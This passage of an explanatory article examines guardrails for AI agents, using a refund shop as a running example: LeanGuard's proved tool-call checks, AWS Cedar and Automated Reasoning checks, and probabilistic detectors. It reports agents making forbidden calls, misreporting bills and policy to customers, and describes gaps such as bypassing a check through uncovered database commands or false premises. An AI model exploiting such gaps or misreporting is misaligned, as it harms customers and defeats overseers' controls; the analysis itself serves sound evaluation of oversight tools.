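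This version is stricter than the original five rules. The permit addresses the case of the stranger with a "verified" email, and the limit on the order's total stops the agent from splitting a $250 refund into two $125 payments.

The check allows a call exactly when at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the program could evaluate all of these without an error. With *p* for permits, *r* for requirements, *f* for prohibitions and *E* for "no errors", the formula is:

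> allow ⇔ (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and E

The kettle refund is allowed because the order belongs to the customer, it is day 12, the total is $80, no other refund exists, and the money goes back to the same card. A $250 refund for a coffee machine is blocked if a manager hasn't approved it, because a refund must meet every requirement.

Because the formula requires at least one permit, the check denies anything that the rules don't mention. If the shop later gives the agent a tool for issuing gift cards, every call to that tool fails until somebody writes a permit for it. Customers will soon complain if the owner forgets to do this. If the check allowed everything by default, the owner might not notice a missing prohibition until the shop had lost money.

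The *E* in the formula handles missing data. Suppose somebody had written the time limit as a prohibition, "the parcel arrived more than 30 days ago", and the delivery date is missing from the record. A program that doesn't check for missing data can't confirm the statement, so it treats it as false and pays. LeanGuard counts the missing date as an error and denies the call.

The table leaves out the rule that faulty goods are always refunded, because a check can stop an action but can't make the agent take one. If the agent ignores the complaint about the kettle, there is no tool call to block. The shop could partly make up for this by blocking the agent from closing a complaint about a faulty item until a refund has gone out or an employee has taken over. That only works if the agent closes complaints through a tool call.

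### The LeanGuard experiment

LeanGuard's rules are programs in Lean, the language for machine-checked proofs. They can refer to the past as well as the present. For example, a rule can require that the agent looked up the order earlier, or that nothing about the order has changed since the customer confirmed the refund. Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what each kind of rule means, then proved that the program's decision matches this definition for every set of rules and every history. Lean checks the proofs once, when somebody builds the rule set, so they don't slow down individual calls.

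The system was tested on τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, with 114 in retail, 50 at an airline and 114 at a telephone company. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them. The final set had 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of code. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, attempted all 278 tasks under three conditions. The first had no check. In the second, the check reported only that a call had not run. In the third, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

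| Result over all five models | No check | Check with bare denials | Check with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes (single attempts at a task), or about 2%. Most either acted on something in the wrong state, such as a flight that had already departed, or were made without a necessary earlier step. The true number may be higher, because the researchers found these calls by checking the old transcripts against the rules, and they couldn't tell from a transcript whether the customer had consented.

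The zeros were to be expected, because LeanGuard sends on only the calls that its rules allow and the count uses the same rules. Any other number would have meant a bug, and Sankar and colleagues themselves write that the result holds "by construction". Their comparison with two other guardrails, which left forbidden calls in 1.6% and 2.6% of episodes, also relies on LeanGuard's rules, so it measures how well those systems enforce them.

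Task completion fell by 3.8 percentage points with bare denials, which is unlikely to be chance, and by 1.8 points with feedback, which could be. The effect of feedback varied by domain. Completion rose by about 2.5 points in the airline and telephone tasks but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail, the domain closest to the refund shop, where all five models did worse. One likely cause is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 158 of the stopped calls broke it.

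### Why three tasks in ten still failed

The check only compares each call with the rules, while the benchmark scores whether the agent finished the customer's task. An agent can fail a task without proposing a forbidden call, for example by choosing a toaster when the customer wanted a kettle, forgetting half the request or giving up early. Even without the check, 27.3% of tasks failed, so the check did not cause most of the failures.

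Some failures begin with a denial. When denials came without feedback, the agents later met the missing condition and completed the action for only 34 of the 620 different actions blocked. With feedback, they did so for 48 of 526. Feedback also stopped some pointless repetition, reducing blocked calls from 271 to 144 for one of the smaller models.

These recovery rates are less alarming because many of the blocked actions weren't good ideas. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 denials that came from the rules by the fix each needed. In 344 cases the right fix was to do nothing, because the policy ruled out the action or the agent had already done it. In 534 the agent had tried to use a tool that wasn't its own, nearly always a setting on the customer's phone. Another 483 needed an earlier step or the customer's approval. The remaining 252 calls contained a wrong value, such as the wrong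 payment method.

For 88 of those 252, a search program found a corrected call and proved that the rules allow it, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases the correction sent a refund to the original payment method, as the shop's third rule requires. The search ran after the experiment, so nobody knows yet whether agents would complete more tasks with its help.

The difference between following rules and succeeding matters for how companies advertise these products. In December 2026, AWS launched Greenlight, a service that drafts rules for agents and checks each tool call against them. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that at the launch, AWS's chief executive Matt Garman argued that small errors add up, so an agent with a 0.1% error rate gets all of 1,000 steps right only about 35% of the time. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 0.999^1000,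 or about 37%.) This is a good reason to worry about long tasks, but a check removes only the errors that break a rule. If one error in ten is a forbidden call and the check prevents all of those, the success rate rises from 37% to 41%.

In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) relays AWS's claim that automated reasoning works with "100% certainty" and reports that companies will therefore need to test each rule only once. That may be true of the rules, but only testing can show how often the agents fail. LeanGuard offered the same kind of certainty about its rules, and its agents still failed about three tasks in ten.

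### What the model judge flagged

The benchmark's policies also contain rules that the researchers didn't formalise. To find violations of these rules, the largest of the five models read the transcripts and flagged calls that seemed to break the written policy. Model judges make mistakes, and this one was also judging its own calls. It flagged 182 calls in the two guarded conditions, all of which LeanGuard had allowed.

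In 108 of these, LeanGuard had a relevant rule and reached a different verdict from the judge. In 71 of those 108, LeanGuard had a record that the customer had confirmed the action, but the judge didn't find the confirmation in the conversation. In some others, the judge flagged agents for switching on roaming, but it didn't have access to the record showing that the phone was abroad.

Some errors came from the simulated confirmation screen rather than the judge. In the experiment, another language model stood in for the screen on which a customer would confirm an action, and it sometimes produced a confirmation that the conversation didn't support. Some of these confirmations left out a limit that the customer had put on the payment. The check itself worked correctly in these cases, but the record it used was false.

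Another 69 calls concerned behaviour for which LeanGuard had no rule, including handing a customer over to a human too early and dealing with requests in the wrong order. (The last five only read data.)

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee needs accurate data as well as a correct specification, and that depends partly on where a rule gets its facts. An example rule in AWS's article denies refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the tool call, whose values the article says come from the model. If the model fills in too recent a date, the rule will let a late refund through. The shop's check can safely take the refund amount from the call, because that is the amount the tool will pay, but it has to look up the delivery date itself.

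The guarantee also assumes that the check covers every call that matters. If the agent can run database commands, it may be able to change an order's delivery date or mark a refund as paid without calling the refund tool. LeanGuard handles general-purpose tools by denying calls whose effects it can't determine. In a second benchmark, this rule blocked 2,728 shell commands, some of which were presumably harmless.

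Consent records also have to be accurate. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once, so a customer's agreement to an $80 refund can't be used to authorize a different one. But the proof doesn't cover the decision about what counts as agreement, such as when a customer writes "fine, whatever" and a language model records it as consent. Having the customer press a button that shows the amount and the card would be much safer.

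Finally, the check governs only tool calls, so the agent can still do harm through what it says. Sankar and colleagues found replies that misreported a bill or misstated company policy, which the rules couldn't block because they weren't tool calls. The refund agent could falsely tell a customer on day 12 that the shop never refunds kettles. The customer would leave without a refund, and the log would contain no forbidden calls.

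Because the check relies on records rather than on what anyone writes in the conversation, it can also limit the damage when somebody tricks the model.

### Scripting the steps instead

With Salesforce's Agent Script, a company instead fixes certain steps and their order in a script, and the language model handles the parts in between. In a scripted refund, the model might identify which item the customer means. The script then looks up the delivery date, compares it with the limit and pays if the date is within it. Because this check is in the script, the model can't skip it.

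Unlike a check, a script can make an action happen, which is an advantage for the faulty-goods rule. If the shop's record lists the kettle as faulty, the script can issue the refund without waiting for the model to propose it.

AWS objects that an agent made entirely of fixed steps is "a traditional application with an LLM interface". AWS sells the competing approach, but its objection is fair for requests that nobody anticipated. A customer might want to return the toaster, keep the kettle at a discount and send the difference to the card. A script without a branch for this has to hand the customer over to an employee. An agent with a check can try different combinations of tools, and the check will stop only the forbidden ones. AWS also points out that a script is still exposed to the model's mistakes wherever it uses the model's output, so if the model picks the wrong item, the script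 will refund that item.

For the shop, combining a script with a separate check seems best. Ordinary refunds follow the same few steps every time, so a script suits them. A check in front of the payment service covers both the script and anything the agent does outside it. AWS accepts that scripts are useful for well-understood work. Its other argument for a separate check is that rules scattered through many scripts and tools become hard to review.

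### Cedar, a language for permissions

AWS's own check uses Cedar, an open-source language for writing permissions. AWS announced the product in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). NVIDIA is also adopting Cedar for software that runs agents in a closed-off environment, as Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*.

Cedar has only permits and prohibitions, so the shop would write its approval requirement as a prohibition on refunds above $200 unless a manager has approved. Cedar allows a call if at least one permit matches and no prohibition does. This rule, as given in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, is close to LeanGuard's formula but has no condition like *E*. The product does check in advance that rules refer to tools and values that exist. A buyer should still ask what happens when a prohibition depends on a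 missing value.

AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example in which a user called "refund-agent" asks to refund $450 on order 12345. The gateway, the software between the agent and its tools, combines the user's login details with the values in the tool call. One rule permits this user to make refunds of less than $500, so the call goes through. The request to Cedar in this example doesn't include the order record, so a shop with the same setup would have to enforce the 30-day limit inside the refund tool, or write code that adds the delivery date from the database to the request.

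Cedar leaves out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse, so a solver can examine a whole set of rules before anyone uses it. AWS gives the example of one rule that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the second blocks every refund that the first was meant to allow, and the analysis reports the conflict.

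The analysis doesn't detect when a rule differs from the written requirement it came from. AWS's own documentation contains a small example, in which the requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less" but the code permits only amounts below $500. The rule is consistent and readable, but it would wrongly refuse a customer who is owed exactly $500.

Standard Cedar rules also check only the current request, according to AWS. The two payments of $125 would therefore both pass a $200 limit. For rules that depend on earlier actions, AWS has a second language, Dogwood, which can keep a running total or require that an approval came before a payment. According to InfoQ (2026), the system then has to store past events, decisions can take longer as the record grows, and the solver-based analysis doesn't work for these conditions. A rule that works when calls arrive one by one can also fail when an agent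 makes several at once.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, these rules look back only over the same session. If a customer gets $125 today and starts a new conversation tomorrow, the total starts again from zero. To enforce a limit per order, the shop needs the order's payment history.

### When a condition is itself a guess

Some rules can be checked exactly, such as a limit on delivery dates, but others depend on a judgement, such as "don't send documents that contain personal data to outside companies". For these, a detector, often a language model, reads the document and returns the probability that it contains personal data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that AgentCore's policy check can use the results of such detectors. The check handles a given score the same way every time, but the score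 may be wrong.

The usual method is to pick a probability threshold, such as 50%, and treat everything below it as safe. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this goes wrong when an agent handles several items. Suppose one message has a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another has a 25% chance. Both are below the threshold, so an agent may send a summary of the two, even though the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

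Their remedy is to carry the probabilities through all the agent's steps and compare only the final risk with a limit. This requires an assumption about how the errors are related, and the convenient one is that they are independent. One of their examples, adapted here to the refund shop, shows the problem. The agent wants to send a customer's complaint letter and a delivery note to the kettle's manufacturer. The letter has a 90% chance of containing personal data, so the agent first runs it through a redaction tool, which fails 10% of the time. The delivery note has a 20% chance of containing personal data, and the agent sends it unredacted.

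If all three events are independent, the letter leaks data with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that either document leaks is:

> 0.09 + 0.20 − (0.09 × 0.20) = 0.272

But the redaction tool may fail on exactly the letters that contain personal data, perhaps because it misses handwritten addresses. The letter's risk is then 0.10. The letter and the note may also never leak at the same time. Then there is no overlap to subtract, and the total risk is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. If the shop blocks anything with a risk of 0.30 or more, it will block the documents if it uses the worst-case calculation and send them if it assumes independence.

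The difference can be much larger. If the agent redacts the letter twice and the two attempts fail independently, the risk of failure falls from 10% to 1%. But a tool that misses an address the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk may stay at 10%.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. Suppose two documents each have a 20% chance of containing the same customer's address, and either both contain it or neither does. The true risk is 20%, but assuming independence gives 36%, so the check may block a harmless email.

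Solko-Breslin and colleagues developed a method that computes an upper bound on the risk without assuming independence. It can use known relationships between errors to tighten the bound. On sequences of computer commands, a calculation that assumed independence missed 4% to 17% of the runs whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, depending on the limit. The new method missed none and took about a fifth of a second on average. When the inputs were strongly related and the limit was 20%, 61% of the blocks made under the independence assumption were justified, compared with 98% under the new method.

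The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random, so the results support the calculation but don't show how accurate real detectors are. The method also gets less useful as a run gets longer. If twenty documents each carry a 5% risk, the total risk could reach 100% in the worst case, and the check would then block everything.

The shop can therefore promise less when a rule relies on a guess. If somebody has properly measured the detector's error rate, the shop can say that the chance of leaking personal data in any one request is below some limit, but not that the agent never leaks it. A limit of 1% would allow an average of up to 100 leaks in 10,000 requests. The same applies if the shop uses a model to judge from a photograph whether a kettle is faulty.

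### The price of wrong refusals

Every check will sometimes stop a legitimate action. In the two guarded conditions on τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 164 broke only the two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's policy. Another 72 failed because the software that supplied the facts mishandled the precision of prices. So up to 236 refusals, or about one in seven, may have been wrong, though some of the 72 might have broken a rule anyway.

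Missing permits can prevent agents from completing far more legitimate tasks. In their second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telephone-company tasks, which seldom required changes, were unaffected, but no travel, finance or legal task succeeded. About half of the lost tasks failed because agents were not allowed to register a patient, a step that everything else in the medical tasks depended on.

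If 2% of the refund shop's 10,000 monthly requests would otherwise involve a forbidden call, a check would block those calls in about 200 requests. If completion also fell by 7.9 points, as it did in the retail tasks, about 790 more requests would go unresolved. These estimates are rough because they draw on tests of small models, with one rule the shop wouldn't need. A forbidden call can also do more harm than an unresolved request, since an employee can pick up the request but may never recover a refund paid to the wrong person. Still, an owner who counts only the forbidden calls would miss most of the effect on customers.

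Before anyone approves a proposed rule, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the rule would have blocked (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). AWS's check also has a log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. The shop could use this mode for a month while employees still approve every refund, and ask an experienced clerk to read each recorded refusal. The clerk would soon notice a rule that turns away the customer who is owed exactly $500. The log can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, because the agent never receives one in log-only mode.

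## Checking answers against rules translated into logic

A check on tool calls doesn't cover what the refund agent tells customers. For text, AWS sells a different product, Automated Reasoning checks. It translates both a company's written policy and each answer into logical formulas, then uses a solver to decide whether the answer follows from the policy. In its preview notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS wrote that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". That is true of the solver, which proves its result, but language models do both translations and can misread a policy or an answer. Somebody therefore has to measure how reliable the translations are.

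### From a park's price list to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, uses an invented park to explain the product they built at Amazon. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are sold in groups of five at 60 cents each and count as a dollar each. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the total expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

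Before the product can check answers, a language model reads the policy piece by piece and lists variables and rules. For example, one variable records whether it is low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 0.75 times the base fee. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. People can review the rules, either as formulas or as "if … then …" template sentences, and test them on sample answers. The company can then use the same translated policy to check every answer.

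To check the chatbot's answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. Here, the premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is low season and she has $35.40, and the conclusion is that she can't enter. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so "d ≤ 30" and "not d > 30" would count as agreement. A reading's confidence score is the share of translations that support it, and by default all three must agree.

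Finally, the solver tests whether the policy and the premises together force the conclusion. In this case they don't. Without credits, the visitor pays 60% of $37.50 plus the $10 fee, which is $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. That is 35 cents more than she has. But the solver finds a case in which she can get in by buying 15 credits for $9. Her discount drops to 25%, so admission costs $38.13. She covers $15 of it with the credits and pays the remaining $23.13 in cash. Including the credits, she spends $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which is six cents less than she has. When asked to judge the chatbot's "No" directly, two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both approved it on the assumption that credits couldn't help because they reduce the discount.

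The product's verdict is Satisfiable, which means that the answer could be true or false depending on something the answer doesn't mention. The visitor would probably call it simply wrong, since she is free to buy credits. In the formulas, the number of credits is an unknown fact rather than her choice, so neither "yes" nor "no" follows from them. Even in the researchers' own example, the verdict depends on how the translation represents the word "can".

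For the refund shop, take a simplified policy: the shop refunds an item exactly when it is faulty and arrived no more than 30 days ago. The main verdicts would then look like this:

| Verdict | Meaning | Answer that could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy and the premises | "Your faulty kettle arrived 12 days ago, so you can have a refund" |
| Invalid | The opposite of the conclusion follows | "Your faulty kettle arrived 45 days ago, so you can have a refund" |
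| Satisfiable | Neither the conclusion nor its opposite follows | "Your kettle arrived 12 days ago, so you can have a refund" (it may not be faulty) |
| Translation Ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree | "Your faulty kettle arrived a month ago, so you can have a refund" (a month could mean 30 or 31 days) |

A check can also return three other results. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the policy. "No Translations" means that the models couldn't express the text in the policy's vocabulary. "Too Complex" means that the text or its translation exceeds a size limit.

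### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues report that the product "exceeds 99% soundness". In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. Here the word stands for a rate:

> soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

A wrong approval is a Valid verdict on an answer that the policy doesn't support. The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, of which 377 were correct. The researchers made most of the 186 incorrect pairs mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or turning a "yes" into a "no". The product checked every pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Any verdict other than Valid counted as a refusal.

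| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| All other answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

These four counts produce very different percentages, depending on the question. The results are as the paper reports them:

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | What share of all decisions were not wrong approvals? | 1 − 10 / 1,689 | 99.4% |
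| Precision | What share of the approved answers were correct? | 169 / 179 | 94.4% |
| False-positive rate | What share of the incorrect answers got through? | 10 / 558 | 1.8% |
| Recall | What share of the correct answers got through? | 169 / 1,131 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | What share of all decisions were right? | (169 + 548) / 1,689 | 42.4% |

The product let very few incorrect answers through, but it also held back about 85% of the correct ones. The 962 wrong refusals don't lower its soundness. Even a useless checker that rejected every answer would score 100% on soundness, because it would make no wrong approvals.

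An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness by abstaining, so they also report recall. In their comparison with other methods, a research system called LINC reached 99.9% soundness, with one wrong approval, but it approved only 75 correct answers and failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several responses from a model, had the highest accuracy, at 83.8%, but it made 118 wrong approvals, which put its soundness at 93.0%.

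Much of the product's caution comes from requiring three translations to agree. With a single translation, it approved 317 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones. Requiring agreement reduced those numbers to 169 and 10. Three language models that judged the answers without translating anything into logic, and approved only when all three agreed, let through 366 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones. The best choice for a company depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal.

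The ten wrong approvals are also a small sample to draw conclusions from. Because the product checked every pair three times, they could come from as few as four incorrect answers.

### A different share of wrong answers

About a third of the answers in the test were incorrect. A real agent may do much better or much worse, and this changes both soundness and precision. Let *w* be the share of incorrect answers, *F* the false-positive rate and *R* the recall. If *F* and *R* stay as they were in the test, then:

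> soundness = 1 − wF
>
> precision = (1 − w)R / ((1 − w)R + wF)

For 10,000 answers, this gives:

| Incorrect answers | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,420 | 9 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 33% (as in the test) | 1,001 | 59 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 747 | 90 | 99.1% | 89.3% |

The checker's soundness hardly changes as the share of incorrect answers rises. If every answer were incorrect, soundness would still be 98.2%, even though every approval would be a mistake. If only 1% of the answers were incorrect, a checker that approved everything would have 99% soundness. A buyer can't interpret the figure without knowing what share of the answers were incorrect.

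An and colleagues prefer soundness to precision because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. A shop owner estimating the month's losses has the same question, and would expect about nine wrong approvals if 5% of the agent's answers were incorrect. But an employee about to act on an approved answer needs to know the precision, which is the share of approved answers that are correct. If half of the agent's answers are incorrect, roughly one approval in nine is wrong.

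Both calculations assume the product catches real mistakes as often as it caught the mechanical ones. An and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, since the errors language models make in practice may differ from a deleted condition or a flipped "yes".

### Is a refusal a failure?

Amazon's researchers argue that low recall means "more deferrals, not more failures". When the verdict is anything other than Valid, the software can return the answer to the language model for revision or pass the case to an employee. They argue that in a regulated business, a wrong promise about a loan does far more harm than a delay.

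The reply is convincing only if the product approves enough answers to save work. Suppose 5% of the refund agent's answers are incorrect. At the first attempt, the product would approve about 1,430 of the month's 10,000 answers and hold back about 8,570. About 8,080 of those held back would be correct. If employees had to read every answer held back, the shop would be close to reviewing everything by hand.

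An and colleagues tested revising answers with policies from six businesses, which people had reviewed and corrected. Three rounds raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, for which the solver returns one case in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. A model can use these cases to change "you can have a refund" to "you can have a refund if the kettle is faulty". On the main test, where nobody had corrected the policies, ten rounds raised the share only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

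These percentages count the product's own approvals, so they don't show that the revised answers were right. A panel of three model judges rejected more than two in five of the revised answers that the product had approved on the main test. The panel also rejects about two-thirds of correct answers, so the true share of mistakes is probably much smaller, but the experiment doesn't show what it is. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so a customer whose answer goes through three revisions could wait up to a minute for the checks alone.

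### A few hours of human correction

The main test was also harder than normal use should be, because the researchers deliberately left the translated policies as the models had written them. In a separate case study, they took Ryanair's refund policy and compared the uncorrected translation with one that people had revised:

| Ryanair policy, 62 decisions | Uncorrected | Corrected by people |
|---|---|---|
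| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Incorrect answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

The correction took "several person-hours", which included repairing rules that the models had translated too literally. The policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Much later it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The models had turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions, so the product labelled a correct answer about a passenger who had been refused boarding "Impossible". The shop's rules on late refunds and faulty goods conflict in the same way.

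Other problems were in the policy itself. It says passengers may get a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether those who took the delayed flight can claim one. Someone at the airline has to decide that, because a more careful translation can't resolve it.

Spending a few hours is reasonable for a policy that the company will use thousands of times. The evidence for the 100% is weak, though, because there were only 18 incorrect answers and the people correcting the policy had held back only about a third of the test questions. More than half of the correct answers still didn't pass the check.

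In June 2026 AWS automated part of this work (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One feature changes the translated policy until it passes the customer's tests, and another rewrites the descriptions of variables that often cause ambiguous translations. The first could save hours, but the policy may pass those tests only because it was adjusted to do so, so the shop should keep some tests out of the process and run them afterwards.

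### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS also advertises a 99% figure, but for accuracy. On its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it promises to identify correct responses "with up to 99% accuracy". The figure dates from August 2025 at the latest, when AWS used it in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and in the title of a longer launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Amazon's Byron Cook, one of the researchers behind the product, repeated it in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026).

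Neither the product page nor the two launch announcements name a dataset, a test or a definition of accuracy for the 99% figure. The launch post walks through a mortgage policy whose sample tests all pass, but doesn't connect those results to the figure.

AWS doesn't link its advertised figure to the paper's 99.4% soundness, though the figure could be that result rounded down. In the paper, "accuracy" is a different measure, on which the product scored 42.4%. If "identifying correct responses" means approving the correct ones, the nearest measure is recall, at 14.9%. The advertised figure could also come from a different test, perhaps with a carefully corrected policy, and "up to" suggests that it is the best of several results. A buyer can resolve this by asking for the four counts behind the figure, which any vendor who has measured accuracy must have.

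In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), AWS repeated its 99% accuracy figure and promised "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". The guarantee applies to the solver's step, while the accuracy figure must also cover the translations into logic, and only testing can establish it.

### What a Valid verdict leaves out

AWS is more careful in its user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, which says that a Valid verdict covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables can express. The guide's example is a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the product may find this Valid. Similarly, the refund agent could add to a correct answer that the money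 will arrive tomorrow. If the shop's policy has no variable for payment times, the product does not check that promise.

The product also takes its premises from the text it receives. If a customer writes that the kettle arrived 12 days ago when the delivery record shows 45, and the agent accepts this, the solver will calculate with 12. A Valid verdict therefore means the answer is right if the stated facts are true. The shop's software could reduce this risk by inserting the recorded delivery date into the text before the check. The guide warns that the product offers no protection against manipulated input and recommends combining it with other filters.

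The product returns its findings but doesn't block anything, so the shop's own software has to hold the reply, read the verdict and decide what happens next. If a developer forgets to handle one of the verdicts, the customer may receive an answer that the solver has proved wrong. The product needs the complete answer before it can start, so the agent can't display its reply word by word as it writes. The product also supports only US English.

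The product also checks only the agent's messages, not its actions. The agent could send a Valid message about the kettle and then refund the toaster instead, so a shop that uses this product still needs a check on tool calls.

### When every translation makes the same mistake

Having three models translate an answer independently will catch many random errors, but all three may misread it in the same way. There is also often no single correct translation to compare theirs with. In their survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam", which can be translated using either a relation between students and exams or a single property, "passed some exam". Both translations are accurate, but the second can't express which exam a student passed. The fake doctor's note gets through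 for the same reason, because whoever chose the variables left out one that the check needed.

Brunello and colleagues also point out that a wrong formula can produce the right verdict. The script that counted 30 days from the order instead of the delivery would pass most tests, because both dates lead to the same decision for most requests. It gives the wrong answer only when a request comes more than 30 days after the order but within 30 days of the delivery.

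Disagreement between translations can help find such cases. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, using a high sampling temperature to bring out different readings. For 12 of the requirements, the solver found that the formulas weren't equivalent. In one example, the text gave a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, and the translations differed on whether exactly 33 and exactly 40 were allowed. The solver returned those two values as the points of disagreement.

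For the shop's first rule, the method might produce the example of a parcel that arrived exactly 30 days ago. The owner can say how the rule should treat that parcel without reading any formulas. Hall and Eiers instead let a model rewrite each requirement until all the translations agreed, and then showed the result to a user. The translations came to agree for all 12 requirements, but agreement means only that the new wording is clear. The user still has to notice if the model picked the wrong reading.

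Another method, round-trip checking, translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into ordinary language, and that text into a second formula. If the solver finds that the two formulas differ, at least one translation changed the meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. At the first attempt, the two formulas matched for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. A model then identified the faulty step and redid it, up to three times, which raised the match rate to between 79% and 86%. When Claude looked for the faulty step in GPT's translations, the match rate rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

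A match doesn't prove that the formula is right. Suppose a model translates "within 30 days of delivery" as 30 days from the order. Translating that formula back into English will give "within 30 days of the order", so the second formula will match the first and the mistake will go undetected. A mismatch doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong either, since the meaning may have changed on the way back. One of the researchers read 25 of the formulas without knowing the results, and found small errors in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed, but no serious ones. With one reader and so few rules, this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that the method is good for deciding which rules a person should read first.

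Amrollahi and colleagues also examined the 26 rules that no method could repair. Some needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and others contained nested conditions, exceptions, or limits that depend on another quantity. Refund policies contain many of these. For example, the limit in "up to 45 days for customers with at least ten orders" depends on the number of orders, and a translation that drops this condition would give every customer 45 days.

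### Steadier decisions, with some errors left

Translating the rules into logic still takes human work and leaves some errors, but it makes decisions much more consistent than giving the policy to a strong model does. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested this at Fujitsu on confidentiality agreements. Its system turns each of a company's 95 guidelines into a formula and a set of narrow true-or-false questions, such as whether a contract covers spoken information. A language model answers the questions from the contract, and a solver applies the formula. The test used five contracts, for a total of 475 decisions, and the company's legal team had verified the correct result for each.

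The researchers ran every decision ten times at temperature zero. PolicyGuard got 93.4% of decisions right in a single run and 92.1% right in all ten. The same model, working directly from the written guidelines instead of formulas, fell from 76.1% to 69.1%. Three other prompting methods lost between 6.8 and 8.9 points.

PolicyGuard gave the same result in all ten runs for 97.0% of the decisions. It was right every time for 92.1%, so it must have been wrong every time for the other 4.9%, or about 23 decisions. Running the system again would not reveal these errors.

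The 93.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every clause compliant would have scored 86.5%. On the clauses that broke a guideline, PolicyGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.7%. The prompted model scored far lower, at 42% to 43%, but a lawyer would still have to read the contracts even with PolicyGuard. Much of the improvement in accuracy didn't require a solver. Giving the model a more precise version of each guideline along with the original raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, so a company may benefit from rewriting its rules even if it never translates them into logic.

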